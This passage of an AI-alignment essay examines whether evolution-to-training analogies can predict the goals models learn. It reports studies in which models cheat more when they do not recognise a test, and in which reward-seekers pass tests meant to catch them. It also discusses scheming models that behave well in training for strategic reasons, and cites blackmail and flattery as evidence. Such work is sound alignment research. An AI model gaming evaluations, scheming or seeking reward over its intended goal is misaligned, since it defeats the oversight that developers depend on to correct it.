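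Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they tested did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Awareness of a test therefore does not always make a model look safer. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made its results substantially better if the stated purpose was correct and worse if it was wrong.

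peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports what looks like a conflicting result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. A single added line, describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced this to 7%. The same line changed the rate for Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. But the line hints at what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked in the same way as the correct purpose in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. peralice calls the result very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

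If a model recognises a test, it may be pursuing a third goal, which is to do what it thinks the tester wants. Good behaviour could then come from either this goal or the intended one, and bad behaviour could mean only that the model misjudged the purpose of the test. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to give the model its beliefs about the grader, partly to avoid this problem. In some of their examples, models that read about the conflict in the prompt sided with users because they thought graders would reward it, so a reward-seeking model could pass a test for reward-seeking.

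This uncertainty also affects judgements about overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, describe their outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's report, so it does not independently measure how common this awareness is.

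### Preferences for features and preferences for goals

An implicit bias toward a feature can look like a bias toward a goal. The agents that chose the yellow gem may have had no preference between pursuing colours and shapes. If their visual processing picked up colour sooner than shape, the first navigation skills they learned would have led to yellow things. The simplicity bias of random networks likewise concerns functions rather than goals.

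A test for a bias toward goals themselves would need two goals whose targets are equally easy to detect, equally common in training and equally quick to give feedback. A consistent preference across seeds would then have to come from something else about the goals. None of the game experiments met these conditions. The experiment with keys and chests came closest, because agents had to recognise both objects, but keys were always scarce in training and so always worth collecting.

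Reward-seeking is a more plausible candidate because satisfying the grader is a single strategy that works across many training environments, whereas the intended goal differs from task to task. This could favor reward-seeking even if the features of each task are easy to detect. The o3 results fit this explanation, but they come from one training run and don't compare environments that have few different tasks with environments that have many.

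The remedy also depends on the explanation. Moving the coin in 2% of levels worked because an agent lost reward in those levels if it ran to the right. More varied tasks can't penalise a model for correctly predicting what the grader rewards, because the grader determines the reward in those tasks too.

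## Which predictions about learned goals the analogy supports

In the game experiments, researchers trained an agent and then worked out its goal. People who want to predict the goals of future AIs have often argued by analogy with evolution instead. Some of their conclusions depend only on features that evolution and training share, while others depend on details that differ between the two.

### A test for arguments from analogy

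An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further way. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as Earth does, and concluded that they might have living inhabitants too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for such arguments.

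We cannot judge whether an analogy supports a prediction by counting similarities. "Is the same colour as" for swans obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as" for lines, but we cannot infer where to find lines of equal length from the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups. We could make the same mistake with selection and gradient descent because their equations match.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions for analogies in science. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the second case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. Paul Bartha later loosened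 both conditions. He allowed other kinds of connection, such as a mathematical proof, and held that only differences that matter to the particular argument count against it.

For arguments from evolution to AI, these conditions give a short test:

1. Name the mechanism that produces the result in evolution.
2. Check that training has this mechanism, and that no known difference stops it from producing the same result.

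Passing the test may show only that a conclusion is worth investigating. Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding helped make natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he then tried to explain a large number of facts with natural selection.

### Success in training and the training objective

The most modest inference denies the AI counterpart of the phenotypic gambit:

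1. Natural selection acts on what organisms do, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour.
2. Training acts on a model's outputs, and different goals can lead to the same outputs.
3. Therefore, success in training does not show that a model pursues its training objective.

Evolution and training both respond to behaviour, whatever its internal cause. If every small black dot a frog sees is a fly, a frog that snaps at black dots eats just as well as one that snaps at flies. Belrose and Pope (2024) discuss this example, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They doubt that there is any precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, and argue that evolution and training only need to produce the right behaviour in situations that are likely to arise. But developers also need to know what a model will do in situations that training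 left out.

The premise about training is enough to support the conclusion, so biology only illustrates it. The agents that ran past the coin are direct evidence. Developers could weaken the premise by also selecting on a model's internal computations, although *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that current methods may not be reliable enough for this.

The inference gives no reason to suspect any particular bad goal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare it to wondering whether a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

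### Goals that training reaches more easily

A stronger inference concerns which goal a model learns when several would earn the same reward:

1. When several outcomes are equally fit, a population tends to reach the one that its genetic variation produces most readily.
2. Training also reaches some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well.
3. Goals differ in how readily training reaches them.
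4. Therefore, among goals that fit training equally well, training favours the more accessible one.

On a ridge of equally good outcomes, the G matrix affects where a population ends up through the same mechanism by which the preconditioner affects where training ends up. The analogy is weaker when a population has to wait for mutations, because ordinary gradient descent has no such wait. Reinforcement learning does have one, because a model can earn reward only for behaviour it tries.

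The premise about goals needs the most evidence from outside biology. Most of the experiments that found a bias measured preferences for features or functions, which can differ from preferences for goals. The argument also becomes circular if "accessible" just means "whatever training produced". Researchers need a separate measure of accessibility, such as the number of examples a model needs to learn each goal when no other goal fits the training data.

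In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) expects that replacing Adam with another optimiser, Lion, would have very little effect on how nice a language model is, whereas the training data would matter a great deal. In experiments on small networks, the choice of optimiser did change the solutions the networks reached, but those experiments did not measure goals. If Pope is right, the preconditioner, the closest mathematical match for the G matrix, affects goals less than the data and earlier training do.

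Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of one model on data that fit two goals, using a different optimiser for each copy. They could then repeat the experiment with one optimiser and several differently pretrained models, and see which change affects the learned goal more.

### Human motives and genetic fitness

The best-known argument from evolution reaches a much stronger conclusion:

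1. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes.
2. Humans nevertheless came to want other things, and many use contraception.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection, since both adjust internal parts to produce some outward behaviour.
4. Therefore, trained AIs will probably want things that their developers did not intend.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an observer who knew only that selection favoured reproduction would have struggled to predict that humans would love ice cream. They expect the same difficulty with AI, calling a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote.

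Pope replies that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through the brain's learning process and innate rewards, and that each person's values then developed through experience. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. On this account, ancestral and modern people are separate training runs, in which the same kind of brain learned from different experiences. When developers release a model, by contrast, they put the same trained model into new situations.

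Barnett and colleagues, who wrote their essay for the AI company Mechanize, also think that learning within a lifetime is the better comparison. They note that someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. This is a favourable example, since people from the same culture disagree about many other moral questions.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has much finer control than natural selection, but draw the opposite lesson. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Looking friendly helped our ancestors, and the genome had no room for complete instructions on how to lie, so genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simple way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters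 directly and can store a vast number of conversational patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect it to find ways of looking friendly that do not involve being friendly.

The two sides disagree about what finer control does. Finer control lets training match the data more closely, which supports Barnett and colleagues if the data cover the situations that matter. But it does not determine which goal a model learns when several match the data equally well.

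Another important difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want it. Language models learn early in training what words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this makes such concepts more likely to shape a model's motivations, but acknowledges that a model can understand a concept without caring about it.

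The mismatch between human motives and genetic fitness has at least two causes. Selection acted only on behaviour, as most training does. It also worked through a small genome that could not specify the concept of fitness, a limitation that language models do not share. The analogy shows that such a process can produce unintended motives. To conclude that it probably will, we would need to know how often models learn unintended goals under different training methods, and whether that rate rises or falls as models improve.

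### Selective breeding

Some critics suggest comparing training to selective breeding instead, because breeders choose both the animals' environment and the traits to select for, much as developers choose a model's data and rewards. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an AI optimist and an AI pessimist, presents both sides of this comparison. The optimist points to loyal dogs and expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly loyal even after they became smarter than humans.

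The pessimist answers with cases in which selective breeding failed. When experimenters selected insects for small groups, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist replies that these breeders had not thought carefully about what they were selecting for, and that AI developers can give far more detailed feedback.

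The two failures have different explanations, and only the second involves genetic constraint. The hens did what the selection criterion rewarded. The insects could have met their criterion by breeding less, but the optimist suggests that cannibalism was the easiest change to make with the variation available.

Breeding is closer to AI training than natural selection is, because people set the selection criterion. But it is limited as evidence because animals don't understand the breeding programme, whereas current models often suspect that they are being tested.

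The optimist also questions whether humans are misaligned with evolution at all. If evolution's target is described as a set of traits, such as mating, finding food, making allies and avoiding disease, people still want to do most of what it favoured. Whether humans count as misaligned therefore depends on how the target is described. Claims about AI have the same problem, since a model could match the numerical reward, the behaviour that developers rewarded or what they intended without matching the other two.

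### Whether the differences matter

Critics also complain that the evolution analogy has predicted nothing about optimisers. For example, it doesn't explain why Adam and AdamW give different results. Comparisons with the brain, by contrast, helped inspire convolutional networks. Supporters reply that evolution and training share general patterns, such as losing old abilities in a new environment, but critics object that supporters noticed these patterns only afterwards.

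The complaint is too broad if it includes the mathematical work. Whitelam, for example, used the equations to predict the average path of a genetic algorithm and confirmed the prediction in simulations. But that prediction was about the path of a network's parameters and does not help us predict a model's goals.

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* accepts that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but argues that, despite the differences, what a process selects for need not become the goal of what it produces. This is a good defence of the modest conclusion that success in training does not guarantee the intended goal. It does not show that misalignment is probable, because that depends on the optimiser, the data and the starting model.

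Pope goes further, arguing that if we know what caused something in evolution, and AI training lacks that cause, we should not mention evolution even as an illustration. He would be right if the genome bottleneck were the only cause of the mismatch. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against broad biological analogies, though they think narrow ones can be useful.

Barnett and colleagues also call the book's theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence that AIs have "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are recognisably human. This is a reasonable objection to the word "alien", but human-like behaviour can still be something developers did not want.

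### Counting the possible schemers

The counting argument for misalignment also concerns which goals are easy to reach, though it does not mention evolution. Carlsmith's 2023 report presents it as a reason to expect scheming, another name for deceptive alignment. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well in training for strategic reasons, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. In the general form given in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

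Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others, yet trained networks do generalise to new problems. Networks can also represent solutions that generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training data and little better than chance on new data.

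Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to prefer one. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "scheming" and "not scheming" gives scheming a probability of one half, while listing a million scheming goals and one honest goal makes scheming almost certain.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, concluding only that scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for it to arise. In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith compares this to guessing where someone ate in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones. If we know nothing about the person's tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess, but evidence about those tastes could easily change it. The success of neural networks shows that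 training favors certain solutions, but not whether schemers are among them.

In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes offers a different defence, that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. A simple goal leaves more of a model's parameters free to take any value, so more parameter settings produce it. One should therefore count parameter settings instead of functions or goals, and doing so also explains why networks generalise.

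For example, suppose a model consists of 20 binary digits. An honest goal fixes 10 of them, leaving 1,024 possible settings, and 100 scheming goals each fix 12, leaving 256 settings each and 25,600 in total. If the digits are set at random, each scheming goal is a quarter as likely as the honest one, but the scheming goals together are 25 times as likely. If each scheming goal instead fixed all 20 digits, there would be only 100 scheming settings, and the honest goal would be about ten times as likely as all the scheming goals together.

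The argument therefore depends on the number and complexity of scheming goals, and nobody has measured either for a real network. Biology supports the correction, since a phenotype's accessibility depends on how many mutations lead to it. But counting parameter settings gives the probability of drawing a solution at random, and gradient descent may reach solutions in different proportions.

Hubinger's simplicity argument is that, under low path dependence, training may favour schemers because their goals can be simpler than an aligned model's. Belrose and Pope object that it is unclear which kind of simplicity matters. They add that spectral bias counts against schemers, because they have to change their behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. But this bias cannot rule out scheming, since language models already respond very differently to requests that differ by a single word.

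Carlsmith also considers simplicity arguments weak, because the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably matters more than a simpler goal. Byrnes agrees that deception takes more computation, but notes that anyone worried about very capable AI already assumes it can plan and deceive. Byrnes would give the counting argument negligible weight for models that cannot scheme.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but their objections do not justify so low a figure. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but predicting confidently that it won't occur requires evidence that training favours something else.

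### Combining selection with a prior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, combines selection for behaviour with the biases that counting and simplicity arguments are meant to capture. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the model's actions. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen the pattern.

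Their main example is a coding model that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that scores its work. To judge a motivation, one asks how much a model that pursued it would increase its own influence after training. Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, influence after release or something closely tied to them.
- Schemers want something that influence would help them achieve later, such as long-term power.
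- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, such as wanting to pass tests and wanting to please the scorer, that together earn the maximum reward.

If some of the tests are wrong, a model whose only goal is to write good code gets less reward than any of these. But selection alone does not determine the outcome, because training usually stops before behaviour is optimal. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which the result depends on the prior as well as the evidence.

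For example, suppose a model's good intentions start with 20 times the influence of a desire to pass tests at any cost. If each batch of faulty tests raises that desire's relative influence by 5%, the two become equal after about 61 batches. After ten batches, good intentions would still have about 12 times the influence.

Mallen and Shlegeris list several possible sources of the prior, which favour different motivations. A counting argument favours schemers over fitness-seekers, while a preference for fast computation favours fitness-seekers. The motivations developers intend might also have a high prior if training makes them salient to the AI. Without measurements of the prior, their model can be used to identify plausible motivations but not to rank them.

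Developers add a second round of selection when they test a model and decide whether to release it. In an "honest test", for example, they credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals itself, but a schemer that wants to be released may refuse. Such tests can therefore favour both good models and competent schemers.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Cultural evolution explains much of what humans want, and it may shape AIs too as they gain better memory and communicate more with each other. The G matrix in biology has the same limitation, because it doesn't describe ideas that people learn from each other.

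### Biases that protect good behaviour

Bias in training can lead towards what developers want, though discussions of it often assume that it leads away. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without discovering ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model. In the example above, good intentions would keep their 20-to-1 advantage indefinitely if the model never happened to exploit a faulty test. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of human friendship, a limit on what genes could encode likewise favoured a trait that most people value.

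Developers sometimes add such a bias deliberately. As *The Standard Analogy* explains, reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. The penalty discourages strategies that the original model would almost never have used, whether good or bad.

In the Lande equation, low genetic variance slows a trait's change in either direction, so the same bias can help or harm. Similarly, a disposition that resists change will survive flawed rewards longer if it is good, but will take longer to correct if it is bad. Whether developers should want more of this resistance depends on the model's dispositions before reinforcement learning begins.

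### Other sources of mismatch

A model can also learn an unintended goal without any help from implicit bias:

| Source of mismatch | Example | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias among equally good solutions | An agent follows colour although following shape earned the same reward | A different optimiser or starting model |
| Wrong training signal | A coding model learns to satisfy faulty tests | Correct tests |
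| Changed environment | An agent keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone | A return to training conditions |

These sources can act together. The bias had already produced the agents' preference for the yellow gem, but the preference became visible only when the researchers tested the agents in a new environment that separated colour from shape.

The usual human examples are weak evidence for genetic constraint in particular. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors and now leads people to eat too much of it, but a changed environment alone can explain this. Even if selection could have produced any taste equally easily, people who evolved where sugar was scarce might still have loved it.

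### Naming a goal in advance

The most ambitious inference is that the analogy lets us predict a specific goal:

1. The G matrix and the selection gradient let biologists predict how traits will change over a few generations.
2. Network training has a corresponding matrix, the tangent kernel, which researchers can measure.
3. Therefore, researchers can name the goal that a model will learn before they train it.

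This inference fails the test because neither the Lande equation nor the kernel gives a list of possible goals. The Lande equation predicts changes in traits that a biologist has already chosen and measured, and the kernel likewise predicts changes in chosen outputs.

There may not be a definite goal to predict. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal. Forecasters can avoid this by predicting what a model will do in a specified test, such as whether it will go to the coin or to the end of the level.

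The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks that aliens who observed our ancestors could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. But those aliens would have learned much more from watching how people behaved than from knowing that selection favours fitness. For AI, this suggests making forecasts partway through training, when a model already has some preferences to observe.

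Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the inference too, since they consider an AI's eventual preferences practically impossible to predict. Their position is hard to test because many different results would fit it. To make a more testable prediction, a forecaster would have to publish, before training began, a list of candidate goals, a probability for each and a test that tells them apart. Comparing those probabilities with the results of many training runs would show whether measurements of accessibility improve on guesses from the reward alone.
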